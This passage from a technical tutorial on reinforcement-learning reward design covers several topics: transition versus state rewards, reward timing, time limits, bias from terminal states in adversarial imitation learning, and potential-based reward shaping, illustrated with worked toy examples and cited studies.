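In this example the averaged reward makes returns look less variable than they are. Ma and Yu explain that averaging removes the variation among rewards that share a state and an action. This cannot increase the variance of the reward at a single step, but it can increase the variance of a whole return. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent pays a deposit of 9 now and gets 10 back at the next step, or neither pays nor receives anything. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 0 either way. Averaging replaces the deposit with a certain charge of 4.5, but the refund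 still depends on the toss, so the return becomes either 4.5 or −4.5. A cautious agent would then avoid this choice, even though it carries no risk under the original reward.

A designer can also average rewards unintentionally. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learns the expected return of each state-action pair. As Ma and Yu point out, using it with a transition reward therefore averages over the possible next states. A risk measure computed from the learned values has the same error.

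### Keeping the whole distribution

The construction in Ma and Yu's Theorem 4 avoids the error. It converts a transition reward, which may be random, into a reward that depends only on the state.

Each new state records the state the agent left, the action it took, the state it reached and the reward it earned for that transition. The agent receives the recorded reward there, whatever it does next. The probability of the next new state is the probability of the next original state multiplied by the probability of the next reward. At the start no transition has happened yet, so the construction adds a blank starting state for each original state, with a reward of 0.

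A policy for the original process carries over if the agent looks only at the part of the record that says where it is now. Ma and Yu prove by induction that every run then has the same probability as its counterpart in the new process. The rewards come in the same order but one step late, after an initial 0. Dividing them all by γ compensates for the delay:

```
original return:  j1 + γ·j2 + γ²·j3 + ...
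new return:       0 + γ·(j1/γ) + γ²·(j2/γ) + γ³·(j3/γ) + ...
```

The two returns are equal in every run, so their distributions are the same, including the mean, variance and Value-at-Risk. Dividing by γ matters more here than in the textbook construction, because without it every return is multiplied by γ. This doesn't change rankings by expected return, but it does change the chance of reaching a fixed target.

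The new process has at most |S|²|A||J| + |S| states, where J is the set of possible rewards, and many of those states may be impossible. In the two rooms with a sticking door and a reward of 1 for passing from L to R, the formula gives 2² × 2 × 2 + 2 = 18 states, but only 8 can occur: one for each of the six possible transitions, which each have a single possible reward, and the two starting states.

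*Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping* shrinks the process further by merging states. Under a fixed policy, two states can merge if they have the same reward and the same probabilities of leading to every other state. What happens next depends only on the agent's current room, so records with the same current room and reward can merge. The 8 states in the two rooms become 3: in L, in R having just come from L, and in R otherwise.

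The same paper notes another drawback besides size. Some methods rely on the process continually returning to all its states, but the enlarged process doesn't, because the agent leaves the blank starting states for good after one step. In the two rooms, merging happens to solve this problem too, because the starting states merge with ordinary ones.

The constructions differ a good deal in size. For n original states, m actions and k possible rewards, they produce the following numbers of states before any merging.

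| Conversion | Number of states | Two rooms | 4 states, 3 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging out the next state | n | 2 | 4 |
| Intermediate state per state-action pair | n + nm | 6 | 16 |
| Intermediate state per transition | n + n²m | 10 | 52 |
| Ma and Yu's record, with k = 2 | n²mk + n | 18 | 100 |

### What a larger state costs

An agent that learns a separate value for every state has to visit more states before it knows what to do. In the four-state version of the two rooms, it has to learn separately that moving is good in LL and in RL, although it is in room L in both.

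Enlarging the state helps only if the agent can observe what the designer added. Suppose the reward depends on the previous room, but the agent sees only the current one and treats each reward as belonging to the room it is about to leave. It then has a single value for each room, so it can't learn to prefer R when it is in L and L when it is in R.

The least obvious drawback is that the agent gains new policies. With two rooms and two actions, there are 4 deterministic policies. The version with memory has four states, so it has 16. One new policy is "move if you have just stayed, and stay if you have just moved". The extra policies do no harm if the designer is only restating an existing transition reward and cares about expected return. In that case, the added information doesn't affect the dynamics or later rewards, so some policy that ignores it is still optimal.

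They can do harm when the memory serves to express a new task. Take the XOR task, which no reward on the original states can express and whose acceptable policies are going to R and going to L. Suppose the designer adds one bit to the state, recording whether the agent has moved yet, and pays 1 for the first move and −1 for each later one. The four original policies now have these returns:

| Policy | Return |
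|---|---|
| Go to R and stay there | 0.5 |
| Go to L and stay there | 0.5 |
| Never move | 0 |
| Always move | −8 |

Among the old policies, the acceptable ones tie for first place, as the task requires. But the agent can see the new bit, and its best policy is to move once and then stay, which returns 1 from either room. An agent that starts in L then ends up in R, and one that starts in R ends up in L, although the designer wanted the agent to end up in the same room wherever it started. A designer who enlarges the state therefore has to compare the policies of the new process, not just the old ones.

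How fast the state grows depends on what it has to remember. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) considers an agent that pursues several objectives, each with its own discount factor. The right weight for each objective then depends on the agent's history. According to the paper, storing the last H steps can require up to the order of (|S| + |A|)^H states, which is about a million for two rooms, two actions and ten steps. But the history affects each weight only through a product of ratios of discount factors, which the agent can update as it goes, so adding one number per objective to the state is enough.

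*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a more general kind of compact memory. A reward machine has a small set of internal states, moves between them based on what happens in the environment, and determines the reward at each step. A machine with one internal state can express any reward of the form R(s,a,s'). Machines with more states can also express rewards that depend on the past, if a finite set of regular expressions (patterns for matching sequences) can distinguish the relevant histories. The bit in the XOR example is a machine with two states. The agent has to consider both the machine's state and the environment's, so a machine with u states multiplies the number of states by up to u.

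### Why the states have to stay fixed

If designers may add anything to the state, they can add the entire history. A state-only reward can then be zero until a run ends and assign any score to each complete run. It can therefore express every ranking of runs of a fixed length, including those for the lamp task from the previous section and the version of XOR in which the agent acts once in each state.

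Most of the differences between the forms also disappear for rankings of policies. In the two rooms, a state-only reward can express all 24 tie-free rankings of the four policies if it is defined on whole histories, but none of them if it is defined on the original states. Going to R, going to L and always moving each produce at least one run that no other policy in the table produces, so the designer can set the value of each without changing the value of any other policy.

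Even a reward on whole histories cannot express every task. If every run ended after a single action, such a reward could not express the XOR task, because each possible run could come from two of the four policies. As the XOR example showed, a reward that ranks the original policies correctly may have an optimal policy outside that set.

Whether a state-only reward can express a task depends on how the states are defined. If the state includes the last action, a state-only reward is in effect a state-action reward. Abel and colleagues, who hold the states fixed, also doubt that it is reasonable to learn rewards on whole histories, since the number of histories grows so quickly with their length. A fair comparison of two forms uses the same states for both and treats any enlargement of the state as a separate design choice with its own drawbacks.

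### When the state is the text so far

When a language model generates text, the state is usually the prompt and the text written so far, so it already contains its own history. An action is the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the next state is the old state with that token added at the end.

The next state determines the other two arguments of the reward, since its last token is the action and everything before that is the previous state. A transition reward R(s,a,s') can therefore be written as a function of s' alone, or of s and a, because they determine s'. The three forms are equivalent except for whether a state's reward counts when the agent arrives or when it next acts. Converting between them requires no averaging over possible next states, so it preserves even risk-sensitive objectives.

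Researchers use all three notations for what is essentially the same reward, a score for the finished text:

- Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, write it as R(s,a,s'), which equals a score r(s') if the next state is a finished text and 0 otherwise. They set γ to 1, so a delay of one step needs no correction.
- *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses r(s,a), which is the score of the response when the action is the token that ends it, and 0 for every other token. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) does the same with a score of 0 or 1 from an automatic checker.
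- *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) uses R(s), a score for the final sequence.

The argument also works when an action is a whole reasoning step instead of a single token. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) defines the state as the question and the steps so far, and gives each new step a reward r(s,a). *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (2025) defines states the same way but rewards only the outcome. The text has to mark where each step begins, for example with a line break. Otherwise two different steps from two different states could produce the same text, and the next state would no longer be enough to identify the action.

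The way a response ends also affects which form the reward can take. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, the end token leads to a final state with no reward. If all responses share that final state, it doesn't contain the text, so the score has to depend on both s and a. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) keeps the finished text as the state, and any further token leaves it unchanged. The score can then depend on the state alone, but the agent should receive it only once. The same review ends generation when the text fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. A system that dropped the oldest text instead would lose part of the previous state.

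Using the full history as the state also makes the number of possible states very large. With a vocabulary of |V| tokens, there are |V|^H possible texts of length H (*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, 2026), so a model will almost never see the same long text twice. Chen and colleagues measured how hard this makes it to estimate the value of a partial solution. They took about 5,000 partial solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems and estimated each one's true value by having the model complete it 20 times. The simplest estimate, which gives every partial solution the average score of 40 attempts at the same problem, had a mean error of 0.164. A neural network trained to predict values did about equally well on unseen data, with errors of 0.161 and 0.169 under two settings.

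One of their remedies, a rough form of state merging, treats partial solutions that contain the same numbers as the same state and averages their final scores. This reduced the error to 0.136, but it gave no improvement on science questions, where numbers are rarer (0.217 against 0.215). Unlike the exact merging in the two rooms, this method can merge states that differ in value, so its success depends on the subject.

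The three forms coincide only if the reward function can use the whole text, and a learned reward model may be given only part of it. *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* (2024) tested reward models that choose among five candidate next steps in a mathematics solution. Without a reward model, the language model solved 78.5% of problems on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 86.2% with a reward model given the full text, 85.8% with one given only the equations, and 82.1% with one given only the equations in the latest step. Removing the explanations made little difference, but also removing the earlier steps lowered accuracy by almost 4 percentage points. A score for the latest step alone is a reward on the action without the state, which is narrower than any of the three forms.

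The forms also differ in what they can express in conversation. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, describe a chat in which each action is a complete reply and the user is the environment. The next state then includes the user's next message, which the state and action don't determine. The transcript up to and including that message also contains the previous state and the action, so a reward on that transcript can express everything a transition reward can. A state-action reward can't, because it gives a reply the same score whether the user answers that it solved the problem or that it made things worse. Knox and colleagues note that the usual methods for training chat models from human preferences use a state-action reward.

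Knox and colleagues also observe that these methods treat each reply as a separate task, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. A designer then can't move the reward to the next state and correct for the delay, because the correction would mean dividing by zero. The agent ignores rewards after the current step, so a reward that depends only on the current state gives it no reason to prefer one reply to another.

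## When the reward is paid

A state-only reward R(s) specifies how much reward a state gives, but not when the agent receives it. The agent receives R(s) when it acts in s under the departure convention, and when it enters s under the arrival convention. The Bellman equation for R(s) in the first section uses the departure convention. An arrival reward is a transition reward that depends only on the next state, R(s,a,s') = R(s').

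In a task that never ends and has a constant discount factor, the choice makes almost no difference. If a run passes through the states s0, s1, s2 and so on, the two returns are:

```
departure:  D = R(s0) + γ·R(s1) + γ²·R(s2) + ...
arrival:    A = R(s1) + γ·R(s2) + γ²·R(s3) + ...

so          A = (D − R(s0)) / γ
```

R(s0) is the same for every policy because the agent has not acted yet, so subtracting it and dividing by γ does not change how policies rank from a given start. In the two rooms, the reward for being in R averages 0.5 at the start. Giving the reward on arrival therefore changes the returns in the first section's table from 9.5 to 10 for going to R and from 0.5 to 0 for going to L, while the return for never or always moving stays at 5.

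Giving the reward on arrival instead of departure changes how starting states compare. With departure rewards, the best values are 10 in room R and 9 in room L, but with arrival rewards both are 10. Someone using these values to decide where to place a robot would therefore prefer R only with departure rewards. The factor 1/γ also affects an agent that earns a bonus for acting randomly, because it increases the rewards but not the bonus.

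### When the run has a last step

Suppose a run stops after N actions. The agent passes through N + 1 states and each convention counts N of them. Departure drops the last state and arrival drops the first:

```
A = (D − R(s0)) / γ + γ^(N−1) · R(sN)
```

The extra term depends on where the agent ends up, so it can change which policy is best. Suppose the agent has two actions left and must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a room worth 1 and then to an empty room. The right door leads to an empty room and then to a room worth 10. Under departure, the second room never counts, so the left door is better, with a return of 0.9 against 0. Under arrival, the right door is better, with a return of 9 against 1.

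With one action left, every action earns the same reward under the departure convention, because the agent receives R(s) for the state it is already in. An agent in room L gets 0 whether it stays or moves, so even a tiny penalty for moving makes it stay. Under the arrival convention, it gets 0 for staying and 1 for moving.

The usual remedy in finite-horizon theory is to add a separate reward for the final state. In *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (2015), for example, the final reward depends only on the state, since no action follows, while every earlier reward depends on a state and an action. Adding γ^N · R(sN) to the departure return restores the original relation between D and A.

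### Terminal states and mixed rewards

The same problem is worse when reaching the goal ends the episode. The agent never acts in the goal, so if rewards are given on departure, it never receives the goal's reward. Suppose the two-room episode ends when the agent enters R. An agent in L earns 0 whether it moves or not, so it has no reason to move. Likewise, an agent receives no penalty for entering a fire square that ends the episode.

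A designer can keep the departure convention by letting the agent take one more action at the goal. This action leads to an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and which has a reward of 0. The goal's value is then R(goal). Standard learning code instead gives terminal states a value of 0, which is correct only if the agent received the reward on entry.

The opposite mistake is to make the goal absorbing while it still gives a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 repeated at every step has a total discounted value of 10. This mistake is easy to make by accident. In a toy game of snakes and ladders in Vidyasagar's *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a player receives 5 for moving to the winning square and −2 for moving to the losing one. Both squares lead back to themselves, so the definition, taken literally, gives the winner 5 at every step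 forever.

Even if the agent collects the goal's reward exactly once, timing matters when the reward also contains action costs. Suppose a goal worth 1 ends the episode, the single move that reaches it costs 0.95, and doing nothing is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9:

```
arrival:    −0.95 + 1       =  0.05   (go)
departure:  −0.95 + 0.9 · 1 = −0.05   (stay)
```

The shift divides the state's reward by γ but leaves the cost of the move unchanged, which alters the balance between them. For a goal worth G, the best decision differs whenever the cost lies between γG and G. That range is narrow at a discount factor of 0.99, but a designer who tunes costs so that a move is barely worthwhile may choose one within it. If the reward is given on departure, dividing the goal's reward by γ removes the difference, just as it corrects for the delay in Ma and Yu's enlarged state. Dividing the whole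 reward by γ doesn't remove the difference, because it increases the cost as well.

### Actions of different lengths

The constant factor 1/γ also requires every action to take the same time. Suppose a short corridor takes one step and leads to a room worth 1, while a long corridor takes five steps and leads to a room worth 1.2. The run ends when the agent collects the room's reward. If rewards are paid on departure and γ = 0.9, the short corridor is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the long one 0.9⁵ × 1.2 ≈ 0.71, so the short corridor is better.

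Suppose the code gives the reward on arrival but credits it to the moment when the agent chose the corridor. The values become 1 and 1.2, so the long corridor is better. The code has in effect divided the short corridor's reward by 0.9 and the long corridor's by 0.59. To avoid this, it has to discount each reward by the time when the agent arrives, which gives 0.9 and 0.71 again.

### Where textbooks and software place the reward

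There is no agreed convention for when a state's reward is paid. Vidyasagar notes that Szepesvári's textbook assigns the reward to time t, while Puterman's and Sutton and Barto's assign it to time t + 1. He chooses t and leaves the t + 1 version to the reader as an easy modification. But in his snakes-and-ladders game a few paragraphs later, he computes the reward at time t from the state at t + 1.

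Some authors write the reward for the action at time t as R_t and others as R_{t+1}, but the return is the same if both give the first reward full weight. What matters is which state the reward depends on and which power of γ multiplies it. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists confusing the labels in code as a common bug, along with pairing a next state with the wrong action, and warns that such errors often degrade learning without crashing the program.

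Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement-learning environments, fits the arrival convention most naturally. Its step function takes an action, computes the next state and then returns R(s,a,s') (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Gymnasium*). But an environment's designer can still compute the reward from the old state, and some did. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, records that the Pusher environment computed two distance terms in its reward from the state before the physics step until version 5, which uses the state after it.

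A second change in the same release shows how much the reward at one step can matter. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, simulated robots used to receive a "healthy" bonus at every step, even when they weren't healthy (roughly, upright). They now receive it only when they are healthy, and they learn faster. If an episode ends as soon as the robot falls, the two versions differ only at the last step, so the old bonus was in effect a departure reward and the new one is an arrival reward.

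In Gymnasium's robotics extension, the Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API* requires the reward from each step to equal a reward function applied to the observation after that step. Whether the agent is rewarded once or repeatedly for reaching a goal can still depend on a setting. The foundation's *Release Notes* describe an option for the maze environments under which the goal stays in place after the agent reaches it and the reward accumulates for as long as the agent remains nearby.

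### Time limits

Many training runs stop after a fixed number of steps. The value of the last state then depends on whether the time limit is part of the task.

Learning algorithms commonly estimate values by bootstrapping, which means adding γ times their current estimate for the next state to the reward they have just received. When a task truly ends, which Gymnasium calls termination, no reward follows, so the next state contributes 0. Gymnasium uses truncation for a run cut short by a time limit. More reward would have followed, so the estimate for the next state still counts. For an agent that has settled in room R, bootstrapping at the time limit gives the correct value of 10, but code that treats the limit as an ending gives 1.

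Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish time limits that are part of the task from those that are only a training convenience. In the first case, the agent needs to observe how much time remains, because the best action can depend on it, so this is another case of enlarging the state. In the second, the algorithm should bootstrap from the last state.

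In their simplest example, an agent starts in state A, where staying gives a reward of 0 and jumping to state B gives 1. B is a trap whose only action gives −1 at every step. The best plan is to stay in A and jump at the last step, which an agent without a clock can't learn if episodes last more than one step. The plan works because the agent receives the −1 for acting in B, and the episode ends before it does. If it received the −1 on entering B, a last-step jump would return 1 − 1 = 0, no better than staying in A.

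Their second example is a grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move costs 1, staying is free, and episodes last at most three steps. The same learning algorithm produces three different behaviours:

- Without a clock, and with the time limit treated as an ending, the agent always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time.
- With a clock, it heads for the nearest goal if there is time and otherwise stays put.
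- With bootstrapping at the time limit, it heads for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy if time is unlimited.

Pardo and colleagues also tested both remedies with PPO, a popular learning algorithm, on simulated robots. Across 19 control tasks, adding the remaining time to the agent's input significantly improved performance and stability. The gain was clearest without discounting, where PPO often did drastically worse if it lacked this input. A one-legged hopping robot that received the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance. This is optimal if the run ends there, but useless if the robot has to keep going. With bootstrapping, a hopper trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

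Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that agents often do reasonably well even when they ignore time limits. The limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, the observations may reveal the time indirectly, or heavy discounting may hide the error.

Bootstrapping at time limits has since become normal practice. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it standard for algorithms that learn from stored experience, and *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for such calculations, handles termination and truncation separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks the distinction as the most consequential implementation detail. Older code is less reliable because Gymnasium's predecessor reported both kinds of ending through a single signal, "done". According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated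 Truncated Step API*, many implementations treated every "done" as a true ending, and this was the main reason for splitting the signal in two.

Another remedy is to continue the run past its nominal end, so that the missing rewards become negligible for the steps that count. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) derives how many extra steps this takes. If no reward exceeds 1 in size and γ is 0.99, the discounted rewards more than k steps ahead add up to at most 100 × 0.99^k. Keeping the error below 1 therefore takes 459 extra steps, which is a large addition if episodes are short.

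### Zero rewards after the end

Giving a terminal state a reward of 0 can favor stopping or continuing, depending on the other rewards. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank. If episodes can end, the constant applies only while the agent is still running. A reward that is always positive then gives the agent an incentive to keep going, and one that is always negative gives it an incentive to stop.

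A designer who writes the reward by hand can take this into account. In adversarial imitation learning, a program generates the reward, and the problem went unnoticed in several well-known methods. The agent has no reward function, only demonstrations by an expert. A second network, the discriminator, learns to estimate the probability D(s,a) that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent then earns more for pairs that look like the expert's. Researchers commonly use one of three formulas:

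- −log(1 − D), which is always positive
- log D, which is always negative
- log D − log(1 − D), which can have either sign

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show that the positive formula can give an agent more reward for looping than for imitating the expert. In their example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A perfectly trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for moving from 1 to 2 and D = 2/3 for moving to the goal, which Kostrikov and colleagues convert to rewards of about 0.3 and 0.477. The move back earns roughly 0, since the expert never makes it. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. Removing the incentive to loop in this example would require the move from 1 to 2 to earn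 less than about 2% of what the move to the goal earns.

The bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, so the agent earned the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from the expert. On the hopping robot, whose episodes end when it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, which was better than behavioural cloning, a method that copies the expert's actions directly. The bias hurt the agent on two tasks where a robot arm had to act quickly. With the positive formula and 600 human demonstrations, it failed completely on both.

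Their solution is to learn a reward for the absorbing state too. They add an indicator to the state that shows whether the episode is over, and include absorbing states in both the expert's and the agent's data. The last step then returns

```
r(sT, aT) + γ · r(absorbing) / (1 − γ)
```

so at a discount factor of 0.99 the absorbing state's reward counts 99 times. With this change the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. Calculating the second term directly proved much less stable than letting the algorithm learn it by bootstrapping.

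Later experiments confirm the bias but differ somewhat on the remedy. In a Lunar Lander game, *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that an agent with the positive formula sometimes hovered at the goal instead of landing. In the largest study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents. In half of their ten tasks, longer episodes went with better behaviour. On those tasks, the positive formula did much better than the others when there was no learned absorbing state, but adding one removed the advantage. They concluded that much of the learning had come from the bias rather than from imitation.

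Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested grid tasks that can end in several ways. In GoToDoor, for example, opening any of four doors ends the episode but only the red one counts as success. Their success rates were:

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
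| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The first two tasks can end only in success, while the other three can also end in failure. Jena and colleagues blame the learned absorbing state's weak results on the fact that all endings share it. If most of the expected return comes from that state, the return depends little on which ending the agent reaches. They used their own version of the method and only three training runs per task, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the explanation is plausible. One way to test it would be to give each ending its own absorbing state.

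Jena and colleagues recommend the formula that can give positive or negative rewards, without a learned absorbing state. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end episodes quickly. That does little harm in a grid where the expert also finishes quickly, but a walking robot learns to fall over. Orsini and colleagues found that this formula, combined with a learned absorbing state, did best on every task with computer-generated demonstrations, though the positive formula did best with human demonstrations.

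The same error occurs in methods that learn values directly from demonstrations, without a separate discriminator. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) identifies it in IQ-Learn, which assumes that absorbing states have a value of 0. The corrected version aims for a fixed high reward on the expert's data and a fixed low one on the agent's, and applies the same rewards after the episode ends. If these rewards are 1 and −1 and γ is 0.99, ending an episode has a value of 100 in the expert's data and −100 in the agent's. In a test where entering a red area ended the episode, the original agent often failed to reach its target, while the corrected one succeeded. *RAPID* (2025) uses this correction for drone navigation, but learns the absorbing state's value by bootstrapping, as Kostrikov and colleagues preferred.

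### Checking an existing implementation

Documentation is often silent about timing, but a few short tests will reveal it.

1. Find the line that computes the reward and see whether it runs before or after the line that updates the state. In a physics simulation, also check that every quantity in the reward comes from the same moment. Farama's release notes for MuJoCo mention reported positions that lagged one simulation step behind.
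2. Build the two rooms with a reward of 1 for R, start in L and move. A first reward of 1 means arrival. A first reward of 0, followed by 1 at the next action, means departure.
3. End an episode at the goal and look at the reward for the last transition. If the goal's reward is missing, the agent will never receive it.
4. Give the learning code a reward of 1, a next state with an estimated value of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9. The target should be 1 after a true ending and 10 after any other step. At a time limit it should also be 10, unless the limit is part of the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a short function that checks the first case.
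5. If the reward includes action costs, or actions differ in length, calculate the discounted return of one short run by hand and compare it with the program's figure.
6. If the reward is learned, replace it with a constant and train again. An agent that still does well is learning from when episodes end, not from the demonstrations.

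## Adding guidance without changing the task

A reward can express the right task and still be hard to learn from. An agent that is rewarded only at the exit of a large maze may wander for a long time before it receives any reward. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. They intend these only to speed up learning, but the agent maximises the total reward, so the additions can change which policy is best.

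One kind of extra reward leaves the task unchanged in any environment. It depends on both the old state and the new one, so it is a transition reward, and it can rarely be written as a reward on states alone.

### Bonuses for events

Suppose the task in the two rooms is to be in room R, which earns 0.2 per step. To help the agent find R, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each move from L to R. An agent that starts in L can then earn the following:

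```
settle in R:       1 + 0.2 · (0.9 + 0.9² + ...)   = 2.8
keep alternating:  (1 + 0.9 · 0.2) / (1 − 0.9²)   ≈ 6.2
```

Without the bonus, settling is worth 1.8 and alternating about 0.9. The bonus makes alternating worth more because the agent can undo its progress without penalty and earn the bonus again. Settling would remain best if the bonus were below 0.2, the reward for one step in R. In a larger environment, the designer usually can't work out such a limit.

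Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that took it towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

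*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) recounts a similar case from a boat-racing game. The agent received rewards for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle through the same targets without finishing the lap.

In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects can tip the dirt back onto the floor and collect it again. The textbook suggests rewarding a clean floor instead, which replaces a reward for an event with a reward for a state.

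### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general remedy. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a rough guess at how promising the state is. At every step the agent then receives an extra reward:

```
F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
```

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. With Φ(L) = 0, Φ(R) = 1 and γ = 0.9, there are four shaping terms in the two rooms:

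| Transition | Potential shaping | Bonus for entering R from L |
|---|---|---|
| L to L | 0 | 0 |
| L to R | 0.9 | 1 |
| R to L | −1 | 0 |
| R to R | −0.1 | 0 |

The main difference is the charge for going back to L. To see that the shaping terms never favour one policy over another, add them up over a run of N steps, with the usual discounting:

```
   γΦ(s1)  −  Φ(s0)
+  γ²Φ(s2) −  γΦ(s1)
+  γ³Φ(s3) −  γ²Φ(s2)
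+  ...
=  γ^N Φ(sN) − Φ(s0)
```

Each positive term in the sum cancels the negative term on the next line, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the run never ends and γ is below 1, γ^N Φ(sN) shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s0). The agent cannot influence its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

In the two rooms, an agent that starts in R and stays there collects −0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of −1. An agent that starts in R and alternates between the rooms collects discounted rewards of −1, 0.81, −0.81 and so on, which also add up to −1.

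*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the argument requires the potentials to be bounded. They always are if the number of states is finite. But in an endless corridor where the potential grows by a factor of 1/0.9 with each step to the right, an agent that always goes right keeps the leftover term γ^N Φ(sN) constant, so it never shrinks to zero.

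The cancellation happens within each run, so shaping preserves more than the ranking of policies. It adds the same amount to the return of every run from a given state, which leaves the spread of returns from that state unchanged. But it can change comparisons between runs that start in different states. With the potentials above, for example, runs from R lose 1 and runs from L lose nothing. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, therefore require equal potentials in all starting states to preserve a ranking of runs.

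Shaping lowers every policy's value in state s, and the value of every action there, by Φ(s). As Klassen notes, choosing Φ = V* would make every optimal value zero and learning easy. With the earlier reward of 1 for being in R, V* is 9 in L and 10 in R. The shaped reward is then 0 for moving in L or staying in R, and −0.9 for the two wrong actions, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Like Skalse and Abate's reward for right actions, this choice requires the designer to know the solution already, so in practice Φ is an estimate of V*.

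### What the theorem requires

The theorem has two halves. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, restates both:

- Sufficiency: if F has the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), every policy that is optimal with the shaped reward is also optimal with the original one, whatever the dynamics and the original reward.
- Necessity: if F doesn't have this form, there are some dynamics T and some reward R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

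Without discounting, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state where no more rewards follow.

To see why the necessity half holds when γ is below 1, suppose two runs from the same state collect different totals of F, and the agent can choose between them. Let the original reward be R = −F/2, so the agent should collect as little F as possible. Shaping changes the reward to −F/2 + F = F/2, so the agent should now collect as much F as possible, and no policy can do both. In the two rooms, let F be the bonus of 1 for passing from L to R. The original reward for passing is then −0.5, so an agent in L should stay there. The shaped reward is +0.5, so it should keep going back and forth.

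This argument applies to every bonus unless its total is the same for every run from a given state. A bonus with that property is potential shaping, with Φ(s) equal to minus the total from s. The total from s is the first bonus plus γ times the total from s', so −Φ(s) = F(s,s') − γΦ(s'). Rearranging gives the shaping formula, F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The necessity half means that a bonus of another form will fail in some environment, though it may be safe in a particular one. A bonus of 0.1 for entering R is not potential shaping, yet it does no harm when each step in R earns 0.2. If the designer knows the dynamics exactly, many other changes are also safe, and Skalse and colleagues characterise all of them. In effect, the designer can choose new optimal values for the states and reduce the rewards of the wrong actions by any amount, much as in Batra's construction.

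Designers often know only part of an environment's dynamics. They may know that it is a grid, for example, but not where the walls are. The original proof allows any dynamics, including jumps between distant squares, so it doesn't settle whether other bonuses are safe when such jumps are impossible. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that they usually aren't. Potential shaping is still the only additive bonus that is safe under all the dynamics the designer considers possible, provided that whenever a state has two possible successors, different actions can lead to them.

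### Testing a bonus with loops

A designer can test a proposed bonus without guessing a potential. For a loop that returns to its starting state after k steps, the designer adds up the discounted bonuses for one lap and divides by 1 − γ^k to get the total for going round forever. The bonus passes if all loops through the same state, each started from that state, give the same total.

The bonus for entering R fails the test because loops from L have different totals. Staying put gives 0, while going to R and back gives 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The potential-based terms pass it because the loops from R have the same total. Staying put gives −0.1/0.1 = −1, and going to L and back gives (−1 + 0.81)/0.19 = −1.

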